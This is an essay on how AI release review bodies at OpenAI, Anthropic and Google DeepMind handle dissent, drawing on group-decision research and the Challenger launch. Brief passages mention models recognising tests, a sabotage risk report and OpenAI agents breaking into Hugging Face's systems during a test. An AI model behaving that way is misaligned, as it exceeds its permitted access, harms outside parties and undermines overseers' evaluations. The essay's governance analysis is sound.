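# Structured Dissent in the Bodies That Approve AI Model Releases

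## What a release review decides and who has the final word

Structured dissent is disagreement that a procedure calls for, protects or records, so that it does not depend on the courage of whoever disagrees. Drug regulators, space agencies and nuclear operators have long experience with it, because they ask groups of experts to judge incomplete evidence about dangerous technology while others wait for approval. Companies that develop the most capable AI models now face the same kind of decision. Before such a company releases a model, a group called the release review body reads the test results and either advises on or decides whether to release it. The final decider, often the chief executive, is the person or board whose decision settles the matter.

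Groups like this can go wrong in well-studied ways. Members may put agreement ahead of realistic appraisal, which the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink, or they may avoid contradicting a leader out of deference to rank. A doubting member's ability to resist these pressures and influence the decision depends partly on formal rules. These rules determine what question the body considers, which papers its members receive, and whether the final decider must wait for the members, answer them or tell anyone that they disagreed.

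### From test scores to residual risk

A review starts from a capability threshold, a written description of something a model can do that would make severe harm markedly more likely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for such risks, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in the first field if it gives a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 would have given. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment without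 human intervention.

Nobody can measure such a threshold directly, so OpenAI's staff run automated proxy tests, each with a warning score set in advance. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, they test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available software tools. They still treat the result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. The scores, with notes on how to interpret them, go into a Capabilities Report, the first document that reaches the reviewers. At OpenAI, the reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean red-teaming (experts attack the model to find dangerous behaviour) or a laboratory study by an outside organisation.

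Reviewers use the scores to reach a finding but are not bound by them, and the room for judgement seems to be growing. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of changes to its safety policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its finding did not require one. Two competent reviewers could have reached different findings from the same evidence on Opus 4.6.

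Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's staff compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm and matches each to the measures against it. The report also covers how well those measures work, any notable gaps in the information, and the residual risk after safeguards. For instance, staff may claim that malicious users cannot get at the capability because the model refuses their requests and its refusals withstand attempts to trick it. Or they may concede that some users will succeed but claim that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable damage. A reviewer can challenge each of these claims separately.

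The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework does not set a probability for "sufficiently". Two reviewers can therefore both apply the rule correctly and reach opposite recommendations, because one would tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and the other would not. Much of the disagreement a review body has to handle is about how much risk to accept, and further test results will not settle it.

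Anthropic presents its evidence in periodic Risk Reports, which read more like an extended argument. The August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) that divides the case into eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists limitations, including that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. This type of argument is called a safety case, meaning a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea earlier, during training. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and describes full safety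 cases as an aspiration it is working towards.

### The possible outcomes

A review can end in release, release with conditions, more tests, or no release. OpenAI's Astra models went through most of these in 2026. In August the company judged that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* recounts that staff then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On September 1 OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI went ahead with the release but added stronger safeguards. It held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as it confirmed in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

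A decision against release is rarely permanent. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards insufficient, the framework has it recommend other deployment conditions or better safeguards that would suffice. The group also undertakes to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the severe risk. This is sensible, since people must be able to act on the group's advice, but it means a cautious member has to propose a workable fix as well as identify a danger.

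Anthropic has weakened the commitment that would support a refusal to release a model. Until February 2026, its policy implied that it would pause development or deployment if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund concluded that dropping this commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, though they came to view the new policy favourably on balance, mainly for its transparency. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it remains free to pause in others. A reviewer who opposes a release can therefore appeal to a fixed commitment only in some cases, and in the rest has to argue that the benefits don't justify the risks.

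### OpenAI: an advisory group and one decider

Appendix B of the April 2025 framework gives the release decision to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as the chief executive or the chief executive's designee. Leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The group assesses the model's capabilities and residual risk, then sends leadership a recommendation with its reasons. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a divided group still produces one position. Leadership then decides whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk.

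Leadership can also decide without the group. The appendix states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so members who want more time cannot stop a release by withholding their advice. They can ask for more tests, but that request is a recommendation, which leadership may turn down. The group cannot impose a hold, meaning a stop on a release until someone has answered a stated objection.

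The board of directors sits above leadership and may reverse a decision "where necessary". Its Safety and Security Committee can see the process, review decisions and demand reports. The appendix lists no events that would trigger any of these steps. If the group advises against a release and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, no rule obliges anyone to report the conflict to the committee. The board's power to reverse the decision then depends on a director hearing about the disagreement and asking about it in time.

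The arrangement has advantages, because one identifiable person answers for the outcome and a small group of specialists cannot block a company indefinitely over a remote danger. The framework also lets the group handle a report urgently when understanding of a model's safety suddenly changes. But the group can influence the decision only by persuading the person who makes it, and that person also chose the group's members. The later section on choosing members discusses how this affects their independence.

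These rules may not last long. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in a document much of which dates from 2023. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks later, it still referred readers to the 2025 framework, in which it had said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level.

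In November OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review to move from research in closed-off test environments to use inside the company, and another to move from there to outside users. It said these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board committee, so the group may not see all of them. The early reviews matter because a model used inside the company can already cause harm, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Someone may have accepted a large part of the risk before a body meets to discuss public release.

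### Anthropic: two officers, with the board told afterwards

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8 has no standing review committee. The company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Anthropic then asks its staff, and usually trusted outsiders, for feedback, with a focus on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The report and feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them.

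The report, the decision and the internal feedback go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after the decision is made. The trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve a release in advance only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's models add relatively little to the danger other developers' models already pose. It can justify almost any release in a competitive market, so there is good reason to put it before people outside management. OpenAI's framework allows a similar adjustment of the company's safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It requires the company to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, but doesn't reserve the decision for the board.

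A Risk Report does not approve a launch. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date can be in public use for months before a Risk Report covers it. Two other provisions apply to individual launches. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions, based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

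The policy requires the drafting, feedback and notification steps just described for Risk Reports, but not for that separate analysis of an individual model. Anthropic may well follow them there in practice; the August Risk Report, for example, has a section on a review process before internal deployment. But the written rules require wide internal criticism only for the periodic report, and the launch itself depends on one officer's approval. Williams and Freund suggested requiring the board to sign off before the company deploys models above a certain level of capability. This would close much of the gap, and they considered the burden relatively low.

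### The rules side by side

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific about who decides. Under the February 2025 version, a model that has reached a "critical capability level" becomes generally available only after an appropriate corporate governance function has found the safety case adequate. The company listed its internal AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that might approve its response to a dangerous capability. A September 2025 revision extended safety-case review to some large-scale internal uses.

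| | OpenAI (framework of April 2025) | Anthropic (policy of July 2026) | Google DeepMind (framework of February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the evidence | Company staff; no team named | Internal subject-matter experts | No team named |
| Who reviews | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who give feedback on Risk Reports, usually some outsiders; no standing committee | A corporate governance body, with three councils as examples |
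| Who appoints the reviewers | The chief executive or a delegate, who also appoints the chair | No rule for internal reviewers | Not specified |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer on Risk Reports and the plans that follow from them; the officer approves relevant deployments | The governance body that judges the safety case |
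| Who else must approve | Nobody | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Not specified |
| Who can reverse | The board | No express power; the board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards | Not specified |

Google DeepMind may have internal rules on the points left blank in its column, but an outsider cannot tell from the published text who would have to be persuaded to stop a release.

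### What becomes of a minority view

None of the formal steps at OpenAI or Anthropic requires a record of who disagreed and why. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, but these records cover the group as a whole. If four members favoured release, three opposed it, and the chair sided with the four, sending leadership a recommendation to release with only the majority's reasons would meet the framework's requirements. The chair may attach the three members' objections, and a careful chair would, but whether the chief executive learns how divided the group was depends on the chair.

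Anthropic's procedure gives objections a better route. Internal feedback goes with the Risk Report to the two deciders, and later to the board and the Trust, so a critical comment can reach people who had no part in the drafting. Yet the policy does not require the deciders to answer the feedback or state which objections they overruled. The company may also use the feedback to improve the report, and an objection that led to a small change in wording can easily be treated as resolved when the person who raised it disagrees. When an external reviewer examines a Risk Report, the review must cover the key claims on which the reviewer disagrees, and Anthropic asks for the review to be published, but there is no equivalent for staff.

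Staff at both companies can report suspected breaches of the rules through separate channels. A minority view need not allege a breach, because a reviewer may find the residual risk too high and still believe that everyone followed the procedure exactly.

### What the law and the White House Accord require

Laws have begun to cover these procedures, mostly by requiring companies to document them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the internal governance practices that ensure these reviews happen. The statute leaves the design of those practices to the company and does not prescribe a review committee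 or a voting rule.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define in advance what level of risk is acceptable and proceed only if the model meets that standard. They also assign responsibility for managing the risks, overseeing that work and checking it. The Code lists room to challenge decisions about systemic risk as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but it does not set out a procedure for dissent.

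OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both regimes, so it gives an idea of how they work in practice. If residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced it. If the risk is acceptable, staff write down why, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This list is useful to a doubter because it can turn "I think this may fail" into a stated condition that colleagues can later check. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee the risks for EU purposes. The framework refers back to Appendix B for the deployment decision, so the chief executive still has the final word. It adds no duty to record disagreement within the Safety Advisory Group.

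The legal documents also set a lower threshold for harm. In them, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Reviewers therefore need to know which document a meeting is applying, because the law may require OpenAI to assess a risk that is too small for its own framework.

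Anthropic likewise keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's binding rules for models it deploys internally are those in its voluntary policy, which the board can change in consultation with the Trust.

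The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI has since let four outside organisations begin assessments from within the company and describes this as part of its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised earlier in September. An auditor or a board committee gives a worried reviewer someone to turn to besides the chief executive, provided the committee hears of the objection before the release is decided.

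## How groups and leaders silence doubts

Rules about who must hear an objection help only if somebody raises one. A release meeting can end without any objections even though several members arrived with doubts. Four mechanisms can produce this result. People often call all of them groupthink, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, sending the chair out of the room may help if members are afraid of the chair, but it won't help if each member has read a different part of the evidence and nobody has put the parts together.

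| Mechanism | What happens to the doubt | How it would look in a release meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement-seeking | A member keeps it back to preserve harmony | Members voice worries in the corridor that they did not voice at the table, even when nobody senior was present |
| Deference to a leader | A member keeps it back, or gives it up, because of the leader's rank | Discussion narrows once the chief executive states a preference and reopens when he or she leaves |
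| Failure to pool facts | No member has the whole doubt, only a piece of it | Members discuss the summary that everyone received, and a result that one specialist has read never comes up |
| Copying earlier speakers | A member drops it because the earlier speakers' confidence looks like evidence | The fifth speaker supports release mainly because four others have, and a different speaking order might have changed the result |

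An anonymous poll after the meeting would reveal doubts that members had withheld to preserve harmony or show deference, but it would reveal little if they had failed to share facts with each other, because every member would then sincerely favour release.

### Groupthink and its tests

Irving Janis developed his theory of groupthink in the early 1970s from failures of American foreign policy, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter from Montgomery College, sets out the theory and much of the research on it. Janis thought the main cause was cohesion, the strength of the ties between a group's members. He believed groupthink could not occur without cohesion, but that a close-knit group would be safe if its norms encouraged disagreement. The danger arose when a cohesive group also had faults in its organisation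 or was under stress. The organisational faults were isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a favoured option, a lack of methodical procedures, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress could come from high stakes, outside threats or recent failures. A release review body of one company's senior staff that meets shortly before a launch could easily meet several of these conditions.

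Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that the group is invulnerable and do not question its morality. They explain warnings away and stereotype their opponents. They censor themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest. On a release review body, a mindguard might be a manager who tells a tester not to bother the chief executive with an inconclusive result.

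Janis's remedies were mostly changes to procedure. He advised leaders to withhold their own opinion when they assign the task, skip many of the meetings and ask every member to voice criticism. He also wanted separate groups to work on the same problem. Members should discuss it with trusted colleagues outside the group and question invited experts, and a different member should play devil's advocate at each meeting. Janis thought President Kennedy had shown the value of such methods in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he relied on largely the same advisers who had failed over the Bay of Pigs. The later section on devil's advocates and premortems covers the experiments on these remedies.

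The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look. People tend to judge a decision by its outcome, which Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* calls outcome bias, and a researcher who starts from a fiasco will probably find fault with the meetings that preceded it. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller objected in 1993 that Janis had generalised from a small, restricted sample, and that his model moved too rigidly from causes to symptoms to failure. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using newly available records. He concluded that Kennedy and Johnson had consulted more outside experts than Janis supposed, and had relied more on their own reading of the situation than on consensus among their advisers.

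Experiments have given the theory only partial support. Won-Woo Park's 1990 review found 16 empirical studies, none of which showed a significant main effect of cohesion on groupthink. Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment also found no sign that cohesion and leadership style combine to produce groupthink, though Janis had predicted they would. James Esser reviewed both case studies and experiments in 1998 and valued the theory chiefly for the research it had prompted. Park tested the full model in an experiment published in 2000 and confirmed only part of it. In 2005, Robert Baron argued that Janis's causes are not necessary for the symptoms and often do not even make them worse. In his view, groupthink is common in ordinary groups and depends on whether members identify with the group, whether the group's norms are prominent, and whether members doubt their own ability to judge the matter.

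The evidence on leadership is better. Leana found that groups with directive leaders discussed fewer alternatives. Clark McCauley reexamined Janis's cases in 1989 and found that promotional leadership, isolation and similarity among members predicted groupthink, while cohesion did not. In an experiment by Eugene Fodor and Terry Smith, leaders with a strong need for power created an atmosphere more prone to groupthink. One result seems to conflict with these findings. Michael Callaway and colleagues found that groups with highly dominant members made better decisions and voiced more disagreement. But several forceful people can argue with each other, so such a group differs from one in which a single forceful person leads quieter colleagues.

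Groupthink is hard to measure because researchers have no agreed standard for identifying it, and many simply count the ideas a group produces. Still, the evidence gives someone setting up a release review body more reason to worry about a chair who announces the desired answer, or members who all come from the same part of the company, than about members liking one another, which is little cause for concern.

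### Facts that stay with one person

A group can miss a danger even when nobody is under pressure. Suppose four reviewers must decide whether to release or delay a model. All four know three facts in favour of release: the model refused nearly all dangerous requests in the standard tests, an outside team failed to break the safeguards, and the monitoring system worked in a trial. Each reviewer also knows one fact that the others do not.

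| Reviewer | Fact against release that only this reviewer knows | Facts for and against, as this reviewer sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity specialist | The outside team attacked an older version of the model | 3 to 1 |
| Evaluation specialist | The model often recognises that it is in a test | 3 to 1 |
| Operations manager | Monitoring does not cover one large customer | 3 to 1 |
| Biologist | Splitting a dangerous request over several chats gets round the refusals | 3 to 1 |
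| All four together | All of the above | 3 to 4 |

If every fact has equal weight, each reviewer has good reason to favour release, but the full evidence favours delay. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985 with groups of four students who had to choose a student president from three candidates. More than 80% of the groups chose the best candidate when every member received all the information, but fewer than a quarter did when the researchers divided his strengths among the members so that each saw only a few. The students were free to share what they knew, but they mostly discussed information they all already had.

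Part of the reason is simple probability, which applies even when no member is timid or dishonest. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all four know has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. In the release example, the group needs all four private facts to tip the balance, and the chance of hearing all of them is 0.3⁴, which is less than 1%.

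In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. The groups also mentioned more of the common facts than of the unique ones, by two standard deviations, which is a very large gap for psychology. Groups that mentioned a larger share of the unique facts made better decisions. This share predicted decision quality better than the proportion of the discussion spent on unique facts, so discussing one specialist's finding at length doesn't make up for failing to hear the others.

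Sharing the facts may not be enough for a good decision. Members who arrive with a preference tend to discount facts that contradict it, and discussion often strengthens those preferences. In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) therefore proposed that groups need to both discuss and process information intensively and with little bias.

This finding applies to AI releases better than most laboratory results do, because the evidence for a release comes from separate specialists. But the experimenters designed the task to have a best answer. Members of a release review body may share everything they know and still disagree about how much risk to accept. They could also read one another's papers before the meeting, which the students could not do.

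### When later speakers copy earlier ones

The order in which members speak can suppress information even if all of them are rational and none is afraid. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a standard model of this in 1992, under the name of informational cascades. Suppose that safe and unsafe models are equally common and that each reviewer's own reading of the evidence is right 70% of the time. The first two reviewers read it as favourable and say so. The third reads it as unfavourable. Taking the first two statements as evidence, she should estimate the chance that the model is safe as

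(0.7² × 0.3) / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.70

and she therefore supports release. The fourth reviewer is now in the same position, because the third reviewer's support told him nothing about what she had read. Everyone after him will follow too. A unanimous vote of ten members then contains the evidence of two.

Real reviewers can explain their reasons, which makes a cascade easier to break. If the third reviewer says "I support release, but my own reading was unfavourable", the fourth learns of an unfavourable reading that a show of hands would have hidden. The later section on collecting judgements describes herding in drug-approval votes and ways to prevent it.

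### Leaders who feel powerful

Tost, Gino and Larrick, in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), tested what happens to a team when its leader feels powerful. In their first study, 106 students worked in 20 teams on a computer simulation of an Everest climb. Each team had an appointed leader and had to combine its members' separate information about weather, health and supplies. The day before, only some of the leaders wrote a few sentences about a time when they had held power over someone. This exercise changed how powerful they felt without giving them extra authority over the team.

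Teammates estimated that leaders who had done the writing exercise talked for about 33% of the time, against 19% for the others. They also rated those who had done the exercise as less open to ideas, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 5.4. Teams whose leaders felt more powerful reached 59% of their goals, while the others reached 76%. Tost and colleagues interpreted these results to mean that leaders who feel powerful talk more, so members conclude that their views are unwelcome and the team loses information it needs.

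In the second study, teams of three had to solve a murder mystery. Every member received the same 45 clues, and eight more were divided among them, which made the task a hidden profile. Some of the people who did the writing exercise wore a "LEADER" tag. *Beware the Long-Winded Leader*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, reports that people who felt powerful made the group less open only when they had the formal role. This fits the researchers' idea that someone can dominate a group only if the other members yield the floor, as they do to a person with a title. In another of the studies, telling leaders that everyone had something unique to contribute made them more open to input, and their teams did better. A chair could easily try that, for instance by reading out each member's speciality at the start.

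These results need replication before anyone relies on them. Twenty teams is a small sample, and students who met for 80 minutes had no jobs at stake. After concerns arose about other papers by Gino, her co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in their joint papers came from. It lists all three studies in this paper as hers. The project published the authors' answers without vetting them, and the listing is not evidence of a fault in this paper. The older findings on directive leaders support a similar conclusion and do not depend on this paper.

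Laboratory studies of students also cannot show how years in an organisation affect people. In 2011, James Detert and Amy Edmondson used interviews and surveys to study employees, and found that they hold unspoken beliefs about when it is risky or improper to speak up. One is that criticising a project amounts to criticising the boss behind it. Others are that employees need solid data or a solution before raising a problem, that they must not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up will harm their careers. Employees who held such beliefs more strongly stayed silent more often, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between people and workplaces. The surveys cannot prove that the beliefs caused the silence. If they did, a friendly new chair will not end the silence quickly, because people brought the beliefs with them from earlier jobs.

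The belief that people need data or a solution before they speak up is a particular problem for safety reviewers, who often have to warn about something that nobody has measured yet. OpenAI's request that its advisory group keep recommendations targeted and non-disruptive could easily reinforce this belief. At a 2024 workshop on AI risk, whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Edmondson said that people also fear seeming incompetent or negative. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described a team whose data scientists gave up analytical practices they considered important because they had less authority than their colleagues.

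### The Challenger launch conference

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the loss to seals that should have kept hot gas from escaping through a joint in the right booster rocket. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold. The Commission took detailed testimony about that night, though its witnesses spoke after the disaster and some had reasons to defend themselves.

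Communication problems began on the first call, at 5:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers explained that low temperatures could affect the rubber O-rings in the joints. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, understood them to be recommending a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed study, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

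The objection was clear on the second call, three hours later. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold O-rings harden and take longer to seal, and compared this to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. The coldest previous launch, with the seals at 53°F, had shown the worst leakage of soot past the first O-ring. The forecast for the next morning was 26°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

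The managers from Marshall attacked the evidence. Someone pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and when others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get the relevant data since October. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that the engineers' data did not change the established case for flying. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Witnesses recalled Mulloy asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy replied that they had taken his words out of context, and that he had been objecting to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

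Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading them. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launch.

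Lund later told the Commission why he had changed his mind. In earlier reviews Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not prove it. He recognised the reversal only days afterwards. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible, because five of the seals did not fail. The engineers had good evidence that the risk was outside their experience, but they now needed evidence that the seals were certain to fail. A release review body makes the same mistake if it asks a tester to show that a model will cause harm instead of asking the developer to show that the model is safe enough.

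When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Hardy told the Commission that anyone who wanted to make a point had been free to do so, and the record contains no order to be quiet. Boisjoly said that he had made his case and respected management's right to decide, so a chair who took his silence as a change of mind would have been mistaken. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept objecting after the call. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the limits the motor was qualified for. They replied that it was not his concern, and that they would pass his objections on in an advisory capacity.

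Around 11:30 that night Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone about the booster recovery ships. He did not mention the O-rings because he thought his level of the organisation had already resolved the issue. The next morning he and Reinartz told the director of Marshall that Thiokol had raised a concern and settled it. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that he would have stopped the launch. These officials had no chance to make that choice, though it is easy to say after an accident what one would have done.

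A second objection that morning failed for a different reason. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might strike the spacecraft. One of its vice presidents testified that he had told NASA's managers that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly", which he meant as a refusal to endorse the launch. NASA's director of shuttle engineering said it had not sounded like the company's usual "no-go". The Commission called Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for again appearing to ask a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. Although ice did not cause the accident, the exchange shows why a review body should ask each member directly whether they support release.

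Deference explains much of what happened that evening, including deference to a customer as well as to a boss. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that remarks such as Hardy's had much effect on him. The people with the final say also never received the facts, which is a failure to pool information across levels of an organisation. Groupthink fits less well. Esser and a colleague, Joanne Lindoerfer, found several of Janis's causes in the record, but the engineers objected for hours rather than censoring themselves to keep the peace.

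### Normalisation of deviance

After most of a decade in the archives, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a disastrous mistake made by people who were largely following NASA's rules. She had at first thought the cause was misconduct. The Commission's report, she told Hond (2025) in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, had suggested "amoral, calculating managers" who ignored the danger under pressure to keep flying.

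Her explanation is the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept something they once treated as a warning, because no disaster follows. The engineers and managers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did and the shuttle returned safely, they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again. Each such flight made further damage look more ordinary. On this account, the decisive errors came years before the conference, and the people who made them did not think they were being reckless.

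Much of the Commission's evidence fits this account. After a 1985 flight damaged a backup seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger. His project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion never entered the system that would have brought it to Aldrich's attention. Even Boisjoly's main chart that night, reused from an earlier presentation, contained the reasons for continuing to fly in normal conditions. He had accepted the risk within the range of past experience and objected to going beyond it.

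Vaughan's explanation also changes what a remedy would have to do. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she criticised the model of the amoral calculator, who weighs up the gains and knowingly does wrong. The threat of punishment may deter such a person, but it is much less likely to deter someone who sincerely believes that the risk is normal. In a review, *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, the philosopher Robert Allinson objected that Vaughan's explanation turns the managers into cogs carrying out routine procedures and makes the disaster look inevitable.

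Allinson has a point about the last night, when people with the relevant expertise said no and others chose to overrule them. Long habit does not explain why nobody told Aldrich, but it helps explain why Thiokol was by then expected to prove its warning about damaged seals. If the Commission is right, the most useful step is to make sure that objections reach the final decider. If Vaughan is right, a review body must also watch its own standards, because an objection that reaches the top will still fail if everyone there has learned to regard the problem as normal. A body that compares each new AI model's failures only with those of the last model risks letting its standards slip in this way. It should also compare them with the limit it originally set, and keep a list of the exceptions it has made since.

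## Release decisions in which doubts were raised

No official inquiry has reconstructed an AI release as the Presidential Commission reconstructed the Challenger launch. Outsiders know about doubts inside AI companies mainly from former directors, employees who spoke to reporters, one unusually frank post-mortem, and undecided lawsuits. The five cases below all concern OpenAI, which has conceded the main facts in some of them. In others, the main facts are still one side's claim.

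### A test in India without the safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in June 2024 in Kevin Roose's New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*. He said that the board learned of the test only through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

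Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it said that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It added that the safety board had not reviewed these trials beforehand but had approved them later. Microsoft's admission, made after its denial, is strong evidence that the bypass happened.

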